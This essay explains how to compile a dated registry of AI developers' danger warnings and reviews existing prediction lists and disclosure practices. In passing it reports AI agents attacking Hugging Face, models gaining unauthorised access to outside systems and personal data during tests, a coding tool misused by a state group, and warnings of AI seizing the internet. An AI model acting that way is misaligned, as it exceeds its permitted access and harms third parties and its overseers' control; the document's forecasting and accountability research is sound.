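# Compiling a dated registry of AI developers' danger claims

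## What a registry of danger claims is and what question it answers

A registry of danger claims is a dated list of AI developers' public warnings about their own technology. For each warning, the compilers record its date, its exact words, and a test for whether it came true. They write the test before they know the outcome, so that nobody can change it to fit. Readers can use the registry to check how often the warnings turn out to be right, which people now judge mostly by impression.

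### The developers and their warnings

Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have issued most of the recent warnings. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier developers. The harms these companies warn about fall mainly into four categories.

- Biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI described its systems as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", a statement reproduced in Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*.
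- Cyberattack. In August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company wrote of Astra, a model it had not yet released, that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities".
- Loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human wishes and that people can no longer stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.
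- Mass unemployment. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale is milder and does not mention lost jobs outright. It speaks of "economic disruption, similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude", in the passage that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) printed.

These are different kinds of statement. OpenAI makes a prediction about biology and admits to not knowing something about Astra, while Hubinger reports what he and his colleagues believe.

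### The dispute over motives

Some critics argue that AI companies benefit from advertising the dangers of their own products. At a conference in New Delhi in October 2026, Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, called the warnings "great PR" and said that talk of wiping out humanity persuades investors that the technology must be powerful, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He also accused companies of using fear to get governments to block cheaper, freely available models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulation in order to sideline its competitors. By June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, and the academic Gary Marcus described their talk of a possible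 slowdown as "pre-IPO marketing" in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues, without assuming bad faith, that the risks may well be real and that the warnings still help to sell the product, "intentional or not".

The case that these claims are sincere rests partly on people with no AI product to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, an October 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics. Over half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. The essay also argues that some heads of AI companies were discussing the danger before they ran those companies. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in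 February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the same risk in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Some insiders have also given up money because of their views. Jacob Coxon, for example, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to raise the alarm.

The chronology is hard to reconcile with the idea that these men invented the worry to promote a product. It is weaker evidence about the wording of any particular warning in 2026, when the same men do have products and shares to sell. The survey shows that outsiders share the worry, but not that it is correct. Actions that go against a company's commercial interests are perhaps better evidence than either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused internal training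 and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, though this too is the company's own account.

Others think the companies say too little. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to fear in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees are more concerned. The prospectus divided readers in the same way. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quoted its phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, instead argues that distant threats draw attention away from harms that AI is already doing, such as expanded surveillance.

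Most of this argument is about why the warnings sound as they do. Whether they are accurate is a separate question, and the one that evidence can address, since a chief executive who exaggerates for investors can still be right and a frightened researcher can be wrong.

### Why remembered warnings do not settle it

People who argue about the accuracy of danger claims usually rely on memory. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a piece for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) listed alarms about jobs, imminent unimaginable risks and loss of control, and said that none of it had happened. He also cited Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and Musk's forecast of a man on Mars. These three are optimistic predictions about other technologies, so they may be evidence about technology executives in general, but not about how often warnings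 of danger come true.

Someone on the other side could write an equally confident page, which might open with Astra. OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model, and 25 days later it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had them. With hundreds of warnings in circulation, either writer can fill a page with true examples, and readers can't tell from either page how many examples the writer left out.

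Memory also provides no test of whether a warning came true. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting code. To anyone who had warned about loss of control, this looked like an example of it. Ng saw "engineering problems to be solved". Neither reading is absurd, and there is no obvious way to settle the disagreement, because nobody had written down beforehand what would count as losing control. Axios's editors, who took the September warnings seriously, still called them "impossible to validate or appraise". That is partly because the warnings are often vague and partly because there is no agreed procedure for checking them.

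### One claim from statement to verdict

An example shows the procedure and its vocabulary. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 the chief scientist of Larkmoor AI, a fictional developer, writes on the company's blog: "Before the end of 2028, people with no computer training will use AI to break into hospital networks."

A danger claim is a public statement by an AI developer, or by someone speaking from inside one, that AI systems pose or will pose a serious harm, or have a capability that could cause one. The same statement from a hospital administrator would not count, however well informed she was. The registry is a list of danger claims that its compilers build under written rules. They use one of these, the inclusion rule, to decide which statements to list, and they fix it before they start to search.

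The Larkmoor sentence satisfies the rule, so in April 2027 a compiler makes an entry for it. Each entry records one assertion. If the chief scientist had added that patients would die as a result, that would need its own entry. The compiler copies the exact words, notes the date and saves a copy of the blog page. Then she writes the resolution criteria, the test that will decide whether the claim came true, with a date and a source of evidence. She might write that the claim is true if a national cybersecurity agency or a criminal court publishes, by 30 June 2029, a finding that someone without training in computing used an AI system to break into a hospital's network between 1 March 2027 and 31 December 2028. Otherwise it is false. She allows the extra six months because a court or agency is unlikely to publish a finding on a December 2028 break-in that same month.

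In May 2029 a court convicts a former van driver of committing such a break-in in October 2028. The published judgment mentions that he had never studied computing. The compiler marks the claim true and cites the judgment.

Her entry is prospective because she made it two years earlier, before anyone knew the outcome. If a second compiler reads about the conviction, searches for anyone who had predicted it, and finds the Larkmoor post, he can copy the same words and date, but his entry is backfilled, meaning that it was recorded after its outcome was known or could have been guessed. An entry made in November 2028, just after the driver's arrest made the news, would also be backfilled. He found the post by starting from the conviction, and that method would never lead him to the warnings that came to nothing.

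The hit rate is the share of judged claims that came true. If the registry holds 40 claims by the middle of 2029, and 25 of them have been judged, 10 true and 15 false, the hit rate is 10 out of 25, or 40%. The 15 claims still open are left out, because dividing by all 40 would count them as failures and give 25%.

Real warnings are seldom as tidy as Larkmoor's, though some include dates. In September 2026 Amodei warned that in six to twelve months an AI system might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize the whole internet, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The window closes in September 2027, so the entry is prospective if a compiler records the warning before then and before there is any sign of how it will turn out. The resolution criteria are harder to write, because Amodei spoke of what AI could do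 and perhaps nobody will try it.

### Capability thresholds

Many danger claims use terms that the developers coined. Each of the big developers has a safety policy, a public document about how it will handle the most severe risks from its models. These policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for added safeguards. "Our model has reached High in biology" is therefore a danger claim, though a reader who doesn't know the term could easily mistake it for a test score.

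Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up the building of better AI. A High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical one "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". For biology, High means roughly that a model gives real help to a novice who wants to make a known weapon. Critical means, among other things, that it enables an expert to develop a dangerous new one. For cybersecurity, OpenAI described Critical in its September announcement about Astra as meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum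 summary of the 2025 text, a model that reaches High in any of the three areas needs security controls, and in biology and cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against misuse before outside release.

The best-known term in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic has changed its meaning twice, which can mislead anyone who compiles old statements. Under the first version of the policy, from September 2023, an ASL number could describe a model as well as the protections around it. From October 2024 it referred only to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds described what models could do. Since February 2026, according to the notes to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company has used ASL numbers only for protections it already maintains, and no longer to define what future models will need. So "ASL-3" in a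 statement from 2023 may describe how dangerous a model is, while in 2026 it describes the protections Anthropic has in place. Outside writers sometimes still use the older meaning. For example, a careful comparison by Forecasting AI Futures, published after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, treated ASL-3 as a level that an AI reaches once it can help novices make biological weapons.

The thresholds also change. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, a model met the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons by significantly helping a team with expert backing to obtain weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July the model had to be able to replace the scarce specialists whose knowledge is now the main barrier, but damage comparable to COVID-19 was enough. A model could therefore meet one version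 and miss the other. Anthropic also revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research in both April and July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI is changing its criteria too. An entry for a threshold claim therefore has to name the version of the policy in force on the day of the statement.

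Developers also often say they "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it is true whenever the tests were inconclusive, even if the model later proves harmless. It may become more common, since Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

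The developer usually both supplies the evidence for a danger claim and decides whether it came true. OpenAI warned about Astra in August and confirmed the warning itself in September. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the new policy, welcomed the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. If the resolution criteria count a developer's own announcement as proof, the hit rate for threshold claims partly measures whether the company's statements agree with each other.

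### What the hit rate leaves out, and the order of work

A verdict of true or false applies only to the claim, not to the person who made it or to whether the warning was reasonable when she gave it. Larkmoor's chief scientist may have written her sentence to impress investors, but the van driver's conviction still makes it true. If hospitals had read her post, tightened their networks and kept every intruder out, the claim would have been false, but the warning would have been well worth giving.

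Warnings about probabilities make this plainer. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Suppose that the true chance was 15%. Then in most possible futures people will be alive in 2036 to observe that it did not happen, and his estimate will still have been sound. (In the remaining futures there is nobody to update the registry.)

Compiling a registry follows a fairly fixed order, and most of the work comes before any judging. Compilers do well to look first at existing lists and how each was put together. They then choose which speakers, documents and dates to search and settle the inclusion rule, before they know which claims will look good or bad. They collect every statement that meets the rule, including the dull ones, save copies of the sources, establish the dates, and freeze the entries so that nobody can reword one unnoticed. Next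 they write the resolution criteria, which they have to finish while the outcome is still open. Then they wait, in some cases for years. When a claim falls due, they judge it against its criteria, and they publish the hit rate along with the number of claims still open and the number that nobody could judge.

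## Lists compiled so far and how each chose its entries

People have collected public statements about AI for well over a decade. Some of their lists contain quotations with no verdict on whether the speaker was right. The lists that do give verdicts mostly track forecasts of what AI will be able to do, few of which are warnings. A compiler of danger claims can borrow entries from all of them but can learn more from their selection methods, which limit what each list can show.

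### Quotations without verdicts

After writing an article on whether talk of AI doom was a Big Tech conspiracy, the journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology executives' statements about existential risk, the possibility that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He started with the heads of the largest technology companies because he thought the press had underreported their views, and he asks readers to tell him what he missed. Many of the entries play the danger down. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos called them "overhyped" in 2018. A registry of danger claims would leave out both remarks, so its readers couldn't tell how many executives played down the danger.

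Lovely gives no written rule for choosing entries. He mixes television interviews with passages from a book and a magazine profile, and includes second-hand accounts of what Google's co-founder Larry Page has said in private. He is careful to include context, though. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told CBS News that the downside of AI was "that humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". In a voice-over, the interviewer then narrowed this to control over disinformation and fake images. Lovely prints both the quote and the voice-over. A compiler who copied only Pichai's words would record a much more serious claim about loss of control than one who relied on the voice-over.

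The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, gathers statements for its AI Safety Index, a comparison of AI companies. Its notes from November 2025 cover eight companies and describe how readily each one's leaders talk about extreme risks, from "regularly" at Anthropic to "rarely" at Meta. The Institute chose quotations to support those descriptions, and several are danger claims with deadlines. Amodei warned Congress in July 2023 that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years, and said in 2025 that it may eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The three-year deadline for the bioweapons claim passed in July 2026, but the Institute was measuring candour and set no test for the claim, so its notes can't settle whether he was right.

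*Artificial Guarantees* is a list of broken promises and inconsistent statements compiled by the campaign group ControlAI. Each entry sets "What They Say" against "What They Do". One pairs Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California. ControlAI includes a statement only if it has found something that seems to contradict it, so the list can't show how often companies keep their word. A contradiction is also not evidence about whether a warning is true.

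The three lists share quotations, but the wording and context sometimes differ. All three include Altman's phrase "lights out for all of us". Lovely records that Altman said it in January 2023 when asked for his worst-case scenario. The Institute lists it under his "early concerns" without the question, which makes it easier to mistake for a prediction. ControlAI contrasts it with two different later statements, so a count of entries would include the remark twice. According to Lovely, Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world" and then added "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The Institute's version has slightly different wording and omits the second part, which removes any hint that he may have been joking.

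Two other collections cover what the companies want governments to do. These policy positions can't come true or false. The compilers were unusually open about how thoroughly they had searched. For *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine person-hours checking which of 27 proposals OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly supported. A blank cell in their table means only that they found no public support, and they warn that a longer search might have found some. Seven of the proposals, including a limit on the computing power used for new models, have only one company listed as a supporter. Some of the blanks for the other two companies may reflect a lack of support, and others may be there because the search was too short.

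Their sources included a longer collection of quotations that someone else had posted on a forum. In August 2023 its compiler believed that it held every relevant announcement and blog post from the three companies, but expected it to be missing a couple of speeches and interviews. When Senator Blumenthal asked Altman at a hearing in May 2023 for his biggest nightmare, Altman talked only about jobs. The compiler noted this in brackets, along with Gary Marcus's complaint that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. A registry that lists only statements could not include an omission like this as an entry. In June 2024 the compiler replaced the collection with a new one and stopped maintaining the old one.

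### Forecasts with verdicts

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has one of the longest scored records. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later, the report grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a one-line reason. The wording is never edited after publication, so every entry is prospective and none can be dropped because it proved embarrassing. Of the 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025 and since graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses.

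That is a hit rate of 48% if only full hits count. The forecasters also give 57%, which counts each partial as half a hit, and counting partials as full hits would give 67%. The choice mattered most for the latest batch of 10 forecasts, which had 2 hits and 5 partials and so scored 20% on the strict count and 45% with half credit. The forecasters advise readers to be suspicious of the partials because they are marking their own work.

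Their strict deadlines also mean that some good forecasts count as misses. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A danger warning that came true two years late would also be marked a miss, which is arguably a more serious problem because people who ignored it would still have suffered the harm.

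The State of AI Report's forecasting record can't show how often other people's remarks come true, because its authors choose what to predict and write each forecast so that they can check it. Only three forecasts in their breakdown by topic concern safety. They also publish a page of their strongest calls, *The Calls We Got Right*, which would give a very different impression if read alone. Even that page includes a call, on the backlash against data centres, that they acknowledge had been graded only partially correct.

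Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has the opposite bias. It lists 44 statements made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. Each statement needed a notable named speaker, a falsifiable claim about AI or automation, a deadline that had passed by 28 August 2026, and a later published assessment. The prediction also had to have failed, so everyone on the list has a hit rate of zero. The errors mostly ran in one direction, with 42 of the 44 statements too optimistic about the deadline. Elon Musk's six entries don't show that he is a worse forecaster than anyone else, because Keenable didn't count his successes or his total forecasts.

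The total also depends on the counting rule. Keenable previously kept one statement per person, which gave a list of 29 people, and reached 44 by counting every statement separately. Keenable marks several entries as doubtful. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of probabilities, and Keenable grades only the early end of it. David Levy won his original bet, which came due in 1978, but is on the list because he lost later extensions of it.

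Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* continues a yearly series on the forum LessWrong. Each year she records predictions, mostly about later years, and judges those that have come due. She calls the collection a "convenience sample" and says she prefers specific claims about the near future. Of the 12 predictions she judged for 2025, one was correct, one was partly correct, and ten were false or mostly false. She points out that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress, so the results don't measure forecasters' accuracy in general.

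The 12 entries also differ in kind. Six date from 2023 and 2024. The other six are predictions made in 2025 about that year, which Taylor backfilled by recording and judging them in a single post. Her open entries are more valuable to a registry because she recorded them while the outcomes were still unknown, and they include several predictions from developers, such as Anthropic's expectation that "powerful AI systems" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027.

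At face value, the hit rate for AI forecasts is 48% in the State of AI Report, 8% in Taylor's list and 0% in Keenable's. The lists cover different forecasters, and their compilers used different rules for choosing entries, so a reader can't tell how much each difference affects the rates.

Lists can also reach the same verdict using different tests. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and both Keenable and Taylor mark this as a failure. Keenable compares the prediction with later estimates of around 25–30% at major companies. Taylor calls it "False in the relevant sense" and adds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. If AI had written 90% of all lines by that September, Keenable would presumably have had to drop the entry, but Taylor might still have called the prediction false.

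Taylor's list contains one clear warning whose predicted date has passed. In 2025, Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote that AI capabilities dangerous enough to cause hundreds of deaths or billions in damage would seemingly arrive that year. Taylor judged this "Likely false" because she saw no strong indication that it was true. That is reasonable up to a point, but Brundage was predicting a capability, which can exist for some time before outsiders see any sign of it.

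An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Its maintainer works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection with the scenario's authors. AI agents gather the evidence, now weekly, and the maintainer approves each change of status. Using a single document has the advantage that the compiler can't choose among speakers, but someone still has to decide which sentences are predictions.

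The statuses are harder to defend. The maintainer's published count lists 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 emerging and 9 not yet testable. The maintainer adds up the first three groups and reports 51%, but predictions that are on track have not come true yet. The tracker also has no status for a failed prediction. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench, a coding test, by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, and the maintainer describes the prediction as behind, although its date has passed. The confirmed predictions are 26% of all 53, or 78% of the 18 that are confirmed or behind. Neither figure is a hit rate, because the tracker doesn't separate predictions that have come due from those that are still open.

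The AI Prophecy Index (2025) calculates its hit rate only from resolved claims. It covers 56 forecasts by three researchers, Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra, and its verdicts are "AI-assisted". Its weakness is its standard of proof. One forecast was that major technology companies would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. The Index marks it confirmed by adding up the revenue of the Microsoft, Google and Amazon cloud businesses, which sell many services besides AI. Its compilers acknowledge that the companies don't report AI revenue separately.

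Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, an anonymous site, marks predictions too vague to score as "Unfalsifiable", a useful status that the other lists lack. It also excludes hedged probabilities without a specific outcome, a rule that would remove quite a lot of developers' danger claims.

### The database of AI timelines

The first large collection covered only predictions of when machines will match human intelligence. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather the predictions, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala classified them. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) analysed 95 of them. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts contradicted each other considerably, and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

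Armstrong then released the data in two versions, one with his own estimate of the median date each prediction implied and one without. In *AI timeline prediction data* he told anyone making their own estimates to use the version without his and to decide on their criteria in advance. This is sensible advice for a registry too, since a judge who has seen someone else's verdict will find it hard to ignore.

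MIRI's *New Paper* (2014) announced a follow-up paper that examined five famous predictions in detail. Selecting famous predictions introduces its own bias. If an expert in the 1960s made a cautious forecast, few people would remember it today, so the famous forecasts will look overconfident even if most of the field was not. The pool of predictions is much larger than five or 95. By 2018, the research project AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

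AI Impacts also edited the 95-prediction database and looked for selection effects in it. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people who made public statements gave earlier dates than demographically similar people did in surveys. One reason is that people who think a technology is close are more likely to work on it and so become experts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median researcher working on human-level AI expected it around two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that field.

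Another reason is that some people have more occasion to state their predictions than others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* illustrates this with ten people who each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it because it is part of the world they are describing. The five who expect it later have no reason to mention it. Someone who collects predictions from the ten books finds only five, centred on the 2020s, although the ten writers' views are centred on 2050. This happens even though every writer is sincere and the collector copies every prediction accurately.

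The database's six predictions from before 1980 are a likely example. They were more optimistic than later ones, which fits the popular story that early AI researchers were wildly overconfident. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger early survey doesn't show the same optimism. This isn't proof, because six predictions is a small sample and the survey may have reached different people.

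Surveys ask everyone the same questions, including people with nothing striking to say, but the results still depend on who replies. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a forecasting exercise whose participants were mostly junior, and three-quarters of them put the chance that human-level AI leads to something like human extinction above 10%. All of this work concerns dates for AI progress. It is unclear whether the same effects push a list of danger claims in the same direction, since companies may have reasons to keep some warnings quiet.

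### No registry of developers' warnings

Five English-language web searches on 4 December 2026 found no registry limited to developers' danger claims. The searches covered scored warnings by chief executives, databases of AI companies' danger claims, scorecards for Amodei and Altman, timelines of models "too dangerous to release", and collections of executives' remarks about extinction. They didn't cover preprint archives or news databases, and could easily have missed a small or private list.

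The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* is one of the nearest matches to this registry because it covers developers' own warnings, but it compares only two memorable cases that a journalist chose. In February 2019, OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news. Seven years later, Anthropic made a similar decision about Claude Mythos Preview, after that model had found thousands of security flaws. The article doesn't show how many warnings came between the two decisions. Public Figure Predictions, on the forecasting website Metaculus, is another near match, but it is not limited to danger.

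The forum post *Please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* describes how its author asked several people in AI safety for a dataset of past predictions that a new technology would bring catastrophe, and found none. The author wanted the dataset to record whether the people giving the warning were also building the technology, and thought it was worth spending up to $20,000 on the dataset. Another writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved wrong, and received none that met the writer's own standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers came disproportionately from one side of the debate, so the result is weak evidence of how many such predictions exist.

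### The lists compared

| List | What it lists | When the compiler recorded it | Who judged it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovely | Technology executives' remarks on existential risk, including dismissals | After each remark | Nobody | Whether anyone was right |
| Forum collection | Three AI companies' statements on regulation | Up to August 2023 | Nobody | Anything about danger claims, except in passing |
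| Wei and colleagues | Support for 27 policy proposals | 2023, in nine person-hours | The compilers, on support only | Whether a blank means a lack of support |
| Future of Life Institute | Leaders' statements at eight companies | Summer and November 2025 | The Institute, on openness about risk | Whether the warnings came true |
| ControlAI | Statements paired with apparent contradictions | After the contradiction | ControlAI | How often companies are consistent |
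| State of AI Report | 69 graded forecasts of its own | Before the outcome | Its authors | How often other people's claims come true |
| AI 2027 tracker | 53 predictions from one scenario | After publication, with most outcomes open | Its maintainer, with AI help | A hit rate, since no status means "failed" |
| Keenable | 44 missed deadlines by 30 people | After the deadline | Keenable, citing later assessments | Any successes |
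| Taylor | Striking predictions, mostly short-term | Yearly, some after the outcome | Taylor | How typical the predictions are |
| AI Prophecy Index | 56 forecasts by three researchers | From 2025, some after the outcome | Its compilers, with AI help | Anything about developers' warnings |
| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 predicted dates for human-level AI | Often many years later | The two researchers | The views of people who made no public prediction |

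## Which speakers and documents count

The existing lists include quotations from hearings, books, blog posts and private conversations, and their entry counts mostly don't distinguish between these sources. The source matters because one company can word the same danger in several ways. In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei signed an essay urging the AI industry to slow down, Anthropic filed a prospectus listing many things that "could" go wrong, and the head of its alignment research gave a numerical estimate of the risk of human extinction. Anthropic would look measured in a registry built only from the prospectus and desperate in one built only from staff posts.

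A compiler can rank sources by how many people have to approve the words and what those people stand to lose if the words are false. Lawyers check every line of a prospectus, while an employee can post a statement without asking anyone. Statements from higher-ranked sources are more deliberate, though not necessarily more accurate. They often contain less information, because the easiest way to make a sentence safe is to remove the number and the date. The table's judgements about hedging are rough, and a compiler could replace them with counts.

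| Rung | Who answers for the words | Hedging | What a registry loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | The company, its directors and signing officers, and the banks selling the shares | Nearly every forecast | Admissions about past incidents |
| Safety policies, system cards, risk reports | The company, partly under state law | Heavy, but in defined terms | Regular findings, including dull ones |
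| Company posts and testimony | The company or the witness | Frequent | First notice of a new capability |
| Chief executives' signed essays | The chief executive and, in practice, the company | Moderate | The reasoning behind a warning |
| Interviews and podcasts | The speaker | Uneven | Numbers and dates |
| Joint letters | Each signer, loosely | Varies with what signers will accept | How many staff agree |
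| Personal posts by staff | The employee | Light | Views that the company has not adopted |
| Resignation statements | The former employee | Light | Accounts of what colleagues think |
| Leaks and press paraphrase | The reporter, for accuracy only | Often lost in the retelling | Remarks that survive nowhere else |

### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public normally files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 includes the prospectus, whose "risk factors" section lists things that could hurt the investment. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

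The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing fill 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives word counts of 69,800 for Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 for Meta's. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as computing contracts that the company must pay for even if demand falls.

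The phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in Anthropic's S-1 made the news. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic acknowledged this concern exists even "within our organization", and called the list of risk factors perhaps the wildest that any company going public had produced. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought the list played down the danger, because existential risk appears "briefly only in the passive voice" and Anthropic mostly treats misaligned AI as a mundane problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

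Both readings are defensible because the two writers compare the filing with different things. The filing is extreme compared with other prospectuses, but Anthropic's researchers had used much stronger language in September. A registry that recorded only the filing would not show that difference.

### Why a risk factor is weak evidence of a forecast

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that the law required. They can sue the company, its directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The lawyer who drafts the risk factors therefore has reason to list too many risks rather than too few, because all of these parties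 may have to pay if she omits a risk that comes about, but nobody sues over a listed risk that doesn't. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

A risk factor shows that the lawyers thought something was possible and serious enough to matter to a shareholder, but not how likely they thought it was. Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and the wording would be the same whether its executives put the chance at one in a thousand or one in three. No outcome could prove the warning false, because even if AI never harms anyone, the harm may still have been possible.

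Legal caution explains the extinction warning less well than the rest, since no shareholders would survive to sue, as they could after a smaller catastrophe. Perhaps Anthropic's staff had made the subject hard to omit. Less than seven weeks earlier, Evan Hubinger had published his estimate of the chance of extinction. At the time, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would cope and offered some mock risk factors, including one about employees who are free to post on social media.

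The section on risks also contains statements of fact, which are more useful to a compiler. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then accessed an individual's personal information. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing also describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that manipulated the coding tool Claude Code in an attempt to break into about 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases. American courts have sometimes found that a company misled investors by presenting something that had already happened as a mere possibility, which gives lawyers a reason to report past incidents plainly. A compiler should separate statements about what has happened from statements about what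 could happen, and expect to learn little from the second group.

### What the law says about false warnings

Shareholders can also sue over misleading statements that executives make outside a filing. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a suit that investors brought against General Motors and its self-driving car company, Cruise, after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet in October 2023. The investors alleged that the companies had misled them about both the accident and the technology. Executives had called the cars "fully driverless" and claimed "Level 4 autonomy". The court held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because they would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the claim over "Level 4 autonomy" proceed, because an industry standard defines Level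 4 and the court could check the statement against that definition.

Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" resemble Level 4 in that a company using the term gives a court, and a registry, something to check. Pao and colleagues advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language and to watch for words like "all" and "fully", which make a general message testable. This is sensible advice for a client, but companies that follow it will make their warnings harder to judge. The three lawyers are partners at Cooley, which according to Semafor is also working on OpenAI's share sale.

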